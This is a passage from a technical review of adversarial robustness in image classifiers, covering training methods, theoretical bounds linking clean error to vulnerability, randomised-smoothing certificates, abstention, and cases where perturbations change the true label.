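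ETA, a method by Gui and colleagues, instead keeps the usual budget and reduces the loss on correctly classified images, so misclassified ones have more influence on training. Like TRADES, it penalises the difference between the outputs on clean and attacked images, but it multiplies this penalty by $\tanh(1 - p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the true label on the clean image. The factor is 0.05 for an image with $p = 0.95$ and 0.60 for the misclassified cat with $p = 0.3$, so the penalty has twelve times the weight for the cat.

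ETA and DDG penalise wrong answers heavily, but they also train the network to predict the true label on the attacked image. TRADES uses the label only on the clean image. With ETA and DDG, a network can make both parts of the loss small only by learning the right answer. If it can't learn that answer, the penalty still favours keeping the wrong prediction unchanged under attack.

ETA and DDG differ in how strongly they attack misclassified images, but both put extra emphasis on the true labels of these images during training. Their results are very similar on CIFAR-100, where Gui et al. and Zhao et al. trained the same kind of network for the same number of epochs. The table also includes MART and the earlier fast method of Tong et al.

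| Method | Attack steps in training | Accuracy under PGD, 10 steps | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MART (2020) | 10 | 32.18% | 26.07% |
| Tong and colleagues (2024) | 1 | 33.56% | 26.61% |
| ETA (2024) | 1 | 34.33% | 26.36% |
| DDG (2026) | 1 | 34.42% | 26.54% |

Under AutoAttack, the four methods are within 0.54 points of each other. With 10,000 test images, each figure has a standard error of about 0.44 points, so these results don't show that any method is more robust than the others. The fast methods reach this level with attacks that need much less computation. Zhao and colleagues report that DDG takes about a tenth of the computation MART does.

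The choice of attack matters even more on CIFAR-10. DDG beats Tong and colleagues' method by 60.44% to 56.36% under ten-step PGD, but the two are almost equal under AutoAttack, at 48.08% and 48.06%. The claim of better robustness therefore depends on the weaker attack. Changing the training target raised accuracy by 1.40 points under PGD but hardly changed it under Carlini–Wagner, so this gain calls for the same caution. There is better evidence for halving the budget for the least confident images, which raised accuracy under both attacks, though by less than half a point each.

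These comparisons measure clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, but not how often an attack changes a wrong prediction. They therefore don't show whether the extra emphasis on misclassified training images leads to fewer mistakes on test images or to mistakes that are harder to change. A predicted-label attack on the trained networks could test this without further training.

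## Testing whether clean errors and vulnerability are separate

A tester can count the images a classifier got wrong before the attack separately from those the attack made it misclassify, but the two kinds of failure may still share a cause. Researchers have argued that fewer clean errors should make a classifier more robust, because if it gets even a few inputs wrong, most other inputs are close to one it gets wrong. Researchers have also argued the opposite, because the features that raise clean accuracy are the ones an attacker can reverse.

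### A few errors within reach of most inputs

Diochnos and colleagues proved a version of the first argument for strings of $n$ bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. Suppose a model is wrong on 1% of the strings. Whichever strings those are, an attacker can turn at least half of all strings into one of them by flipping at most about $1.17\sqrt{n}$ bits, which is 117 flips for strings of 10,000 bits. With twice as many flips, the attacker can do this to 99% of strings.

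The proof starts with the set of strings the model gets wrong and adds every string one flip away, then those two flips away, and so on. The attacker succeeds on exactly the strings in the enlarged set, so the best error set for the model is the one that grows most slowly. An isoperimetric inequality shows that this set is a Hamming ball, which contains every string within a certain number of flips of one centre, much as the circle is the shape with the shortest boundary for a given area. If the centre is the string of all zeros, the ball contains the strings with the fewest ones.

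1. The number of ones in a random string of 10,000 bits averages 5,000, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}/2 = 50$.
2. The lowest 1% of a normal distribution lies at least 2.33 standard deviations below the average. A ball with 1% of the strings therefore contains those with up to about 4,884 ones.
3. Half of all strings have at most 5,000 ones, and about 117 flips take any of them into the ball.

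In general, if the model is wrong on a share $\mu$ of long strings, the number of flips that raises the error to $\mu'$ is at most about

$$r \approx \frac{\sqrt{n}}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(\mu') - \Phi^{-1}(\mu)\Big)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share of the normal distribution into a number of standard deviations. Reducing the clean error helps surprisingly little. With an error of 0.01% instead of 1%, the formula gives 186 flips, only 60% more for a model with a hundredth of the errors.

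The theorem relies on the error-region definition, under which the attacker succeeds by reaching any input where the model's label is wrong. Suppose the true label is 1 for 1% of strings and the model always answers 0. Its robust accuracy is 99% and its prediction stability is 100% at any budget, yet the theorem applies because the attacker can turn half of all strings into ones whose true label is 1. The theorem therefore doesn't directly limit either measure.

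Gilmer and colleagues (2018) had earlier applied the same kind of argument to points spread evenly over a sphere. Among sets of equal size on a sphere, a cap grows most slowly when expanded to include nearby points. If the errors cover 1% of a sphere of radius 1 in 10,000 dimensions, at least half of the sphere lies within about 0.023 of an error, while two random points are typically 1.41 apart. Mahloujifar and colleagues extended the argument to every "concentrated" space, where any set with at least half of the probability lies close to most points. They left open whether images form such a space, and Diochnos and colleagues also say their bounds don't cover images.

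There is good reason to doubt that images are concentrated at the usual budgets. The concentration argument applies to any set of inputs, including the set of all cat pictures. If cats made up a tenth of a concentrated space, at least half of all pictures would lie within the budget of a cat picture, and an attacker could turn pictures of dogs and trucks into actual pictures of cats. Evaluators choose budgets like 8/255 to prevent this. If they have chosen well, images aren't concentrated at that scale, and a small clean error doesn't by itself guarantee that most images are close to a misclassified one.

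### Errors in random noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, looked for a link that applies to real networks. They added normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every colour value of an image and counted how often the classifier then got it wrong. For a linear classifier, whose decision boundary is flat, this error rate $\mu$ determines the straight-line distance from the clean image to the nearest error:

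$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, the distance to the boundary is 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image lies $0.1 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 5.54$ from the original, more than 20 times as far. The noise spreads over 3,072 directions and only one of them leads straight to the boundary, so an attacker who knows that direction can cross it with a much smaller change.

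Ford and colleagues then tested neural networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level that gave a 1% error rate and used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the linear prediction. The prediction was least accurate for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, whose errors were farther away than predicted. It can also be far off for a single image. For one picture of a panda, the predicted distance was 0.246, based on how often the network labelled noisy copies "miniature poodle", but an attack that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024.

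A theorem supports this link only for noisy images. For any classifier, at least half of the noisy copies of an image lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. The clean image could still be farther from an error if the classifier were right everywhere near it. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues is a partial example, because adversarial training made it more robust to small perturbations without making it more accurate in noise.

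Errors on noisy images also differ from clean errors. One CIFAR-10 network trained on images with noise of $\sigma = 0.15$ classified 99.9% of noisy training images and 77.5% of noisy test images correctly. With ordinary training, its clean accuracy was 95%. A classifier could in principle label every clean image correctly and still misclassify many noisy ones, so these results don't show that vulnerability is connected to the clean error that a tester subtracts. Ford and colleagues point out that the results are compatible with adversarial training lowering clean accuracy for the same reason.

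*When adversarial examples are excusable* has more direct evidence on whether the two kinds of failure differ. In its controlled image task, clean errors lay mostly near the true boundary between classes, but attacks could cause mistakes almost anywhere, often obvious ones. When attacks were restricted to the manifold, the set of images that belong to the task, adversarial errors fell by 90%. Training with random noise had a similar effect. The remaining errors lay mostly near the true boundary and resembled the difficult clean ones. So on this task, most of the vulnerability seems to come from how the classifier treats images outside the manifold, and only a small part from the difficulty that also causes clean errors.

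### Accuracy from features an attacker can reverse

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows the opposite link in a constructed two-label problem where no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The true label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The first feature, $x_1$, equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. Each of the $d$ other features is normally distributed with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is small.

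With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, the sign of any one weak feature matches the label about 51% of the time. But the average of all the weak features has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by $2\eta = 0.06$ can move each weak feature's mean from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, so the weak features have the same distribution as they would under the opposite label. The same budget is far too small to change the sign of $x_1$.

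To derive the bound, let $\alpha$ be the classifier's error rate on clean inputs where $x_1$ is right, and $\beta$ its error rate where $x_1$ is wrong, both averaged over the two labels. The clean error is then

$$p\alpha + (1-p)\beta$$

After the attack, an input with label $y$ and a correct $x_1$ looks exactly like a clean input with label $-y$ and a wrong $x_1$. The classifier answers $-y$ on such inputs except when it makes an error, so it gives the correct answer $y$ with probability $\beta$. By the same reasoning, it is right with probability $\alpha$ on attacked inputs where $x_1$ is wrong. Its accuracy under this attack is therefore $p\beta + (1-p)\alpha$. If the clean error is at most $\delta$ and $p \geq 0.5$, then

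$$p\beta + (1-p)\alpha \;\leq\; \frac{p}{1-p}\Big((1-p)\beta + p\alpha\Big) \;\leq\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p = 0.95$, the fraction is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. On clean inputs, $x_1$ is wrong 5% of the time. A classifier with a total error of 1% can get at most a fifth of those inputs wrong, so it must usually follow the weak features when they conflict with $x_1$. Under attack, they conflict on 95% of inputs, and now the weak features are wrong. The classifier is right on at most a fifth of those inputs, which limits robust accuracy to $0.95 \times 0.2 = 0.19$.

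Two simple classifiers illustrate the trade-off using the earlier groups. The second classifier's values follow from the normal distribution with $\eta = 3/\sqrt{d}$.

| | Uses only $x_1$ | Averages the weak features |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clean accuracy | 95% | 99.9% |
| Robust accuracy | 95% | 0.1% |
| Prediction stability | 100% | 0.1% |
| Broken by attack | 0% | 99.7% |
| Stable errors | 5% | 0% |

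Switching from the first classifier to the second would remove nearly all the clean errors and make nearly every correct answer vulnerable. The choice of features determines both counts, even though they are separate.

Trained networks show a similar pattern, though not always. On CIFAR-10, Tsipras and colleagues measured clean accuracy of 92.2% with ordinary training, and 89.6%, 86.5% and 79.6% with training against PGD at budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. On MNIST, training against a budget of 0.1 barely changed clean accuracy, which was 99.4% compared with 99.3% for ordinary training. With few training images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, especially on MNIST.

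### How far apart real classes are

In the invented problem, the attacker can make one class look like the other in everything except $x_1$. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) argues that real image classes are too far apart for this. The paper measures the $\ell_\infty$ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest distance found, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column divides the distance between training images by the budget.

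| Dataset | From test to training images | Between training images | Budget | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 | 36 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 | 3.0 |

Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's classes into broader ones such as "dog" and "bird". For SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, the measurements leave out a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. The closest two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differ by 54 colour levels in at least one pixel value, and an attack that changes each image by up to 8 levels could close a gap of only 16.

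If every pair of classes is at least $2r$ apart, a perfect classifier exists for any budget below $r$. It chooses the class whose nearest member is closest to the image. After an attack, the image is still less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other, so the label stays correct. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification and attribute it to current training methods.

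Their measurements are weaker evidence than this conclusion suggests, because they cover only samples, while the proof depends on the distance between whole classes. Random points in thousands of dimensions are usually far apart even when their classes overlap. Data from Tsipras and colleagues' invented problem would pass the same test. With 3,072 weak features and $\eta = 3/\sqrt{d}$, the perturbation budget that defeats accurate classifiers is about 0.11. Among 50,000 samples, the closest two with different labels would almost certainly be more than 3 apart, which is over 27 times the budget, compared with about 7 times for CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't prove that perfect accuracy and robustness are possible on the full distribution, though they expect both to be high on these test sets.

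Even if the perfect classifier exists, it may be impossible to learn. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that, for any training set size, there is a family of problems that each have a classifier with 100% robust accuracy, yet every learning algorithm has an average robust accuracy below 51% across the family. On the same problems, a simple algorithm learns a linear classifier with 100% clean accuracy. The problems are specially constructed, so the theorem doesn't settle whether images are like them, but it shows that the existence of a robust classifier doesn't guarantee that better training will find it.

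Yang and colleagues' results suggest that learning is a large part of the difficulty. Their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 99.8% on the training images and a robust accuracy of about 93% under ten-step PGD. On test images, these fell to 83.5% and 43.5%. The network could be both accurate and fairly robust on the same images, but much of its robustness didn't carry over to new ones.

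### Exponential misalignment

Salvatore and colleagues proposed another cause of vulnerability in March 2026. For each class, they define a network's perceptual manifold as the set of all possible images that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. They argue that this set extends in so many directions that almost any image lies close to it. They call the mismatch with human perception "exponential misalignment" because the volume of a set usually grows exponentially with its dimension.

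To sample the set for "cat", they start from random noise and change the pixels to raise the network's confidence in "cat" until it passes 90%. They then compute the variances $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_D$ of many samples along their main directions and estimate the dimension as

$$d_{\text{PR}} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in others, the result is 10. Real CIFAR-10 images of one class have a dimension of about 10 by this measure. For the network with ordinary training, whose robust accuracy is zero, the set has a dimension of about 3,060 of a possible 3,072. Results on ImageNet were similar, with over 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions for an ordinary ResNet-50 and about 20 for real images.

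Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from zero to over 70%, the more robust networks had sets with lower dimensions, down to about 250. Random images also lay farther from the sets with lower dimensions. For the most robust networks, people could recognise a horse, a dog or a deer in samples from a few classes with especially low dimensions, whereas most samples looked like noise. All 18 networks take images of the same size, so the number of pixels can't explain why some are more robust than others.

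The correlation doesn't show that a high dimension causes vulnerability, and the method itself may produce part of the correlation. A tiny change to noise is enough to raise a fragile network's confidence above 90%, so its samples remain almost pure noise, which varies in every direction. A robust network requires larger, more structured changes. The estimated dimension may therefore partly measure how easily small changes affect the output. The 90% threshold is also stricter for robust networks, whose confidence on correctly classified images is typically 60% to 70%, compared with 95% or more for ordinary networks. A stronger test would directly train networks to have lower dimensions and check whether robust accuracy rises.

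The ordinary network has a nearly maximal dimension and is completely vulnerable to attack, yet its clean accuracy is 94.78%. The proposed cause could therefore explain why an attack breaks correct answers without explaining the network's mistakes on ordinary test images.

### What a fall in accuracy can establish

The fall from clean to robust accuracy does support causal claims about a trained classifier's individual predictions. For each image in group $B$, the tester keeps the classifier fixed and changes only the image, so the perturbation caused the error. The attack can't have caused an error that was there before it. These claims hold even if the classifier's clean errors and its vulnerability have the same cause in training.

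Testing a claim about what would happen under different training requires comparing networks. Yang and colleagues trained several networks with and without dropout, which can help a network generalise. The values below, in percentage points, follow from the networks' clean and robust accuracies under ten-step PGD.

| Dataset and training | Clean error, without → with dropout | Broken by attack, without → with dropout |
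|---|---:|---:|
| SVHN, PGD | 8.3 → 7.0 | 37.5 → 35.2 |
| SVHN, TRADES with weight 3 | 8.2 → 5.9 | 37.5 → 31.7 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 16.5 → 14.8 | 40.0 → 42.1 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES with weight 6 | 15.5 → 15.3 | 35.9 → 32.4 |

Dropout lowered the clean error in all four cases. The share of images broken by the attack fell in three cases and rose by two points in the other, although that rise could come from variation between training runs. On SVHN, dropout reduced both kinds of failure, so reducing one doesn't require increasing the other. In the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy fell slightly, from 43.5% to 43.1%, even though there were fewer clean errors. Developers therefore can't assume that reducing a large clean error will raise robust accuracy by the same amount, or at all.

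A fall in accuracy also does not show that vulnerability is unavoidable. That would require evidence that the data are concentrated, that the classes overlap within the budget, or that no feasible training set is large enough. The accuracies of one classifier do not establish any of these. Attributing some of the clean errors to adversarial training requires a matched network with ordinary training, as in Bunzel's comparisons.

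The most useful experiment would change one part of training at a time, repeat each version with several random seeds, and record all five groups on the same test images. If clean errors and broken answers rose and fell together across many changes, a shared cause would become more plausible. The image-level records would also show whether an attack breaks the images that a new version starts getting right, which the totals can't show.

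## What an unchanged prediction guarantees

PGD can find an input that changes a prediction, but its failure to find one doesn't prove that none exists. A certificate is a proof that a classifier gives the same label to every input within a stated radius of the original. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) distinguish exact methods from conservative ones. An exact method always determines whether a prediction is stable within the radius, but works only on fairly small networks. A conservative method scales better but may fail to certify a stable prediction. Their method, randomised smoothing, is conservative and works with a base network of any size.

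### Randomised smoothing

The method builds a new classifier $g$ from an ordinary network $f$. The label $g(x)$ is the one that $f$ gives most often when random noise, normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, is added to every colour value of $x$:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\ \Pr\big[f(x + \eta) = c\big], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling. Certification works as follows for a hypothetical image with $\sigma = 0.25$.

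1. The network labels 100 noisy copies of the picture. The most common label, say "cat", becomes the candidate.
2. The network labels 100,000 new noisy copies, and 99,000 of them come out as "cat".
3. A standard confidence bound shows, with 99.9% confidence, that the true probability of "cat" is at least 98.9%. This lower limit is $p_A$.
4. If $p_A$ is 50% or less, the procedure abstains. Otherwise it returns "cat" with the radius

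$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A) = 0.25 \times 2.29 = 0.57$$

The radius is an $\ell_2$ distance. Cohen and colleagues prove that if an attacker moves the picture by a distance $d$, the probability of "cat" is still at least $\Phi(2.29 - d/\sigma)$, whatever the network. That probability is at least 90% after a move of 0.25 and at least 61% after a move of 0.5. It can't fall to 50% before the move reaches the radius, 0.57, so "cat" remains the most common label until then.

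The guarantee covers $g$, not the original network $f$, and has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong for each picture. It can also be far too cautious. With 100,000 copies and $\sigma = 0.25$, the largest radius the procedure can certify is about 0.95, even for a constant classifier, whose prediction never changes.

An $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 is also small. It allows a change of 127 levels in one colour value, or about 4 levels in each of a thousand values. A certificate would need an $\ell_2$ radius of about 6.1 to cover the whole $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255 on ImageNet.

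### A certificate of stability

None of these four steps uses the true label. If the picture shows a dog, the procedure still returns "cat" with a radius of 0.57. The certificate therefore guarantees prediction stability for one input, whether the prediction is right or wrong.

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier both labels correctly and certifies at a radius of at least $r$. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues used a smoothed classifier with 67% clean accuracy to reach a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5 on a sample of 500 ImageNet images. At a radius of 3, the best certified accuracy was 12%. These figures don't indicate what newer methods can certify.

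The check needs true labels, which a deployed system doesn't have. The system can still compute a certified radius for each image it receives, even if an attacker has already altered the image. If the attacker moved the image by less than that radius, the original lies inside the certified region and would have received the same prediction. The operator then knows that the attack didn't change the prediction, but not whether the prediction is correct.

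Cohen and colleagues don't report how many wrong answers their method could certify. Up to 33% of the images could have a wrong label and a certified radius of at least 0.5. If the system answered only when the radius was that large, it would answer for 49% to 82% of images, and 0% to 40% of those answers would be wrong.

Counting the certified wrong answers would also give a lower bound on the number of stable errors, while PGD gives an upper estimate. If PGD left 120 of a smoothed classifier's wrong predictions unchanged and certificates covered 70 of them, the true number would be between 70 and 120, apart from the small chance of a faulty certificate.

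Merkli and colleagues' warning about robust inaccuracy applies to such certified mistakes, which some training methods may encourage. In *Improving the Certified Robustness of Neural Networks via Consistency Regularization*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) first tried training a network to keep its wrong label under small changes to each training image it misclassified. Verified error, their measure of how often certification fails, fell sharply, but so did clean accuracy.

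Xu and colleagues' final method keeps the true label as the target and adds a penalty for changes in the output, with more weight on misclassified images. On CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 2/255, it raised certified robustness from 58.6% to 62.8% compared with the method it builds on, while clean accuracy fell from 80.0% to 77.7%. At 8/255, certified robustness rose from 26.7% to 29.8% and clean accuracy fell from 51.3% to 47.6%. They attribute the loss of accuracy at 2/255 to the penalty, which preserves the network's output around images it misclassifies.

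In *Position* (2025), Cullen, Montague and colleagues argue that current certificates may offer "more security theater than actual security" to users who don't know the technical details. A user who takes "certified" to mean "correct" would be misled in this way.

### Answers without a radius

Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds on the hardware of 2019, so Cohen and colleagues also describe a cheaper procedure for ordinary prediction. It labels fewer noisy copies, returns the most common label if that label is clearly ahead of the runner-up, and otherwise abstains. It doesn't calculate a radius. Their ImageNet results with $\sigma = 0.25$ were as follows:

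| Noisy copies per image | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Abstained |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

Almost all the wrong answers were the smoothed classifier's own. Cohen and colleagues checked this by comparing the answers with the classifier's most common label over 100,000 copies. With 10,000 copies, the procedure returned the smoothed classifier's own label on 99% of images, including 30% where that label was wrong. Without a radius, nobody knows how many of these wrong answers a small perturbation would change, so the 30% isn't a count of stable errors.

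Using 10,000 copies instead of 100 reduced abstentions by 11 percentage points. Seven of those points became wrong answers and four became correct ones, so the extra abstentions with 100 copies had mostly prevented mistakes. The error rate among the answers rose from 26% to 30%.

An attacker can also use abstention against the system. In the cat example, a perturbation of 0.56 lies inside the certified radius but could lower the probability of "cat" to 52%. With 100 copies, the procedure would usually abstain, even though the smoothed classifier's label would still be "cat".

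### Abstaining to avoid mistakes

Whether abstention counts as a success depends on what the classifier is for. *Playing it Safe* (2019) trains a classifier with "abstain" as an extra label and counts either the true label or an abstention as correct under attack. This suits a system that can pass difficult cases to a person. But a classifier that always abstained under attack would get a perfect score, so the evaluator must also report how often it answers.

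*Robust Privacy* (2026), which uses smoothing to protect private information, reports every abstention when it measures certified radii, because hiding abstentions would overstate the guarantee. When it tests attacks that try to extract information, it makes the classifier always answer. Otherwise, an attack could fail just because the classifier abstained.

In *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) prove that in two-class problems, a classifier with an abstain option can become more robust, by their measures, only by doing worse on unperturbed inputs. This is true no matter which region it abstains in. Their experiments on MNIST showed the same trade-off with ten classes.

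A well-chosen abstention rule can still remove many mistakes while losing few robustly correct predictions. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) scores each CIFAR-10 test image by how uncertain its true label is. When a robust classifier abstained on the 2% of images with the most uncertain labels, its clean accuracy rose from 89.7% to 90.3% and its robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 59.5% to 60.4%. By these figures, about 80 of the 200 refused images (40%) were clean errors, compared with 10% of the whole test set. Only about 30 had been robustly correct.

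This rule flags doubtful labels and a rule based on stability flags predictions that change easily, so neither catches a stable mistake on an image whose true label is clear. The classifier's confidence may catch some of these mistakes, since *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022) found that robust models' confidence helps reject wrong answers on both clean and attacked images.

A system can also use a second model instead of refusing to answer. *Robust and Accurate* (2022) uses a smoothed selector to send each input to either a smoothed classifier or a more accurate one that isn't robust. It reports significant certified robustness on ImageNet with almost no loss of clean accuracy. The operator gets more correct answers overall, but only some of them come with a guarantee.

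### When the old answer becomes wrong

Certified accuracy compares the prediction on every altered image with the true label of the original. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) points out that practical evaluations don't check the true labels of the altered images. This is harmless as long as perturbations preserve the true class, the condition earlier called truth proximity. If a perturbation turns a 3 into a 5, a classifier that still predicts "3" is wrong but is counted as correct.

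In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) call a perturbed input an invariance-based adversarial example if the classifier was right about the original and its prediction stays the same even though the perturbation changed the true label.

They show how this can happen with points on two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions. The classifier has to predict which sphere a point is on, but it ignores ten of the dimensions. It still classifies nearly every test point correctly, because the other 490 dimensions almost determine the distance from the centre. An attacker can take a point on the inner sphere and scale up only its ten ignored coordinates until it lies on the outer sphere. This moves a typical point by about 0.70. The other 490 coordinates haven't changed, so the classifier still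 predicts "inner".

Jacobsen and colleagues then tried the idea on MNIST digits. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) extended the study in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, and the figures used here are theirs. For each of 100 test digits, a program searched for a similar training digit with a different label, after small rotations, shifts and changes of size. It then changed the test digit towards that training digit, within the budget. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand.

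Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unmodified. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the altered digit gave it the same new label.

| $\ell_\infty$ budget | How the digit was altered | People agreed on a new label |
|---:|---|---:|
| 0.3 | by the program | 21% |
| 0.3 | by hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | by the program | 37% |
| 0.4 | by hand | 88% |

When the program could change a limited number of pixels by any amount, it succeeded on 55% of digits, with a median of 25 of the 784 pixels changed. People agreed unanimously on the labels of 98 out of 100 unmodified digits, and over 90% agreed on each of the other two.

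Tramèr and colleagues gave the altered digits to a model that another group had certified at 87% accuracy for a budget of 0.4. On the 100 digits altered by the program, the model gave the original label 96% of the time and agreed with people 63% of the time. On the 50 altered by hand, it agreed with people only 12% of the time. The proof behind the certificate was correct, but it concerned whether the model keeps the original label, and people often gave these altered digits a different label.

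Both measures count the model's mistake as a success here. If people now see a 5 and the model still answers "3", prediction stability counts the image because the answer is unchanged, and robust accuracy counts it because the test set labels it "3". The image goes into group $A$, "stays correct", so the difference between the two numbers doesn't show the mistake. A model that correctly switched to "5" would score lower on both measures.

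A model that always agreed with people would change its answer on 44 of the 50 digits altered by hand at a budget of 0.4. Its robust accuracy on those digits would therefore be at most 12%, compared with the 87% certified for the other model on the full test set.

More robust models did worse on the digits whose label had changed. At a budget of 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people on 33% of them, and the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against PGD at that budget agreed on none. These percentages come from only about 20 digits. Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks against PGD at different budgets, and agreement with people fell as the training budget grew. Adding small rotations and shifts during training improved agreement, but networks trained at large budgets still did worse than the undefended one.

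### Why the test set doesn't reveal it

A model that keeps the wrong label on altered digits can still have high clean accuracy because its test set lacks such digits. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with an invented problem in which one feature, equal to $+0.5$ or $-0.5$, defines the true class. A second feature, equal to $+1$ or $-1$, is almost unrelated to the class in general but matches it, say, 95% of the time in the collected data.

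An attacker with a budget of 0.99 can reverse the sign of the first feature but not the second. A model that uses only the second feature therefore has about 95% robust accuracy and 100% stability. Nothing in the test set shows that this model ignores the one feature that matters.

The MNIST results also weaken an argument discussed earlier, because the distance between digits in a dataset doesn't show how far a digit must move before people read it differently. Yang and colleagues found that the closest MNIST training digits with different labels are 0.737 apart, which would leave room for a perfectly robust classifier at a budget of 0.3. But people changed their labels on a fifth to a quarter of the digits at that budget.

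A better distance measure would solve the problem only if it placed each image closer to every image with the same true label than to any image with a different label. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as the classification task, because anyone who had it could label any image correctly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

### How often this happens at standard budgets

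The MNIST budget of 0.3 lets each pixel change by about 76/255, almost ten times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues cite smaller perturbations that affect what people see. On CIFAR-10, changes of 25/255 can reliably mislead people, and 32/255 can gradually turn one class into another. On ImageNet, 16/255 can be enough to make a picture of a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, and "shower curtain" is also an ImageNet class.

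These budgets are three to four times the usual ones, so these results don't show that the problem is common at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or 4/255 on ImageNet. At those standard budgets, it is probably rare for clear images but may be less rare for images whose label is already doubtful, since a small alteration could change how people label them. None of these studies measured how often people's labels change at the standard budgets. A tester could measure this by asking people to label images altered to change their class, as Tramèr and colleagues did.

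The same caution applies to the ImageNet certificates. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using an $\ell_2$ perturbation of 19, which is 38 times the radius of 0.5 in Cohen and colleagues' main result. They note that datasets with small objects are more exposed to this problem, because a small perturbation can cover the object.

### Robust models and human judgements

Reznik and colleagues compared robust ImageNet classifiers with people on images far from any test image. They used an image generator to search for pictures on which two classifiers confidently chose different labels, such as "lion" and "race car". For each of the six pairs among four robust models, and each of 56 combinations of labels, they kept the three pictures with the strongest disagreement, for a total of 1,008 images. Sixty participants then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each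 image.

On images built to make one model disagree with another, the four models matched individual participants' choices only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The majority choice of the other participants matched those choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even when all ten people agreed, the models matched their choice only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time.

The design explains part of this result. The two models in a pair always chose opposite labels, and participants could choose only between those two, so every choice matched exactly one model. The average over the four models therefore had to be about 50%, but one model could still have done much better than the others. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one model's predictions, that model scored 85.5% to 87.9%. No model stood out in this way with the real participants.

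The results on other images are better evidence of a general gap. The four models matched people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time on images built from pairs of the other models. Another 17 robust models, which were not used to make the images, matched people 60.7% to 73.2% of the time. Two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time on average, while these 17 models agreed with a participant 67.3% of the time. But all the images were selected for disagreement between robust models, so the gap on ordinary photographs could be much smaller.

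Reznik and colleagues found no significant correlation across the 17 models between accuracy under PGD and agreement with people. Of the four main models, ResNet-101 has the lowest robust accuracy and Swin-L the highest, but ResNet-101 agreed with people significantly more often than Swin-L did on adversarial images generated against other models. The models also differ in architecture and training, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of robustness.

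The generated images also lie outside the usual budget around any test image, and Reznik and colleagues say their results don't show a failure of robustness within that budget. A model could have a valid certificate at 4/255 for every image in the ImageNet test set and still disagree with people about the generated images, because the certificates don't cover them.
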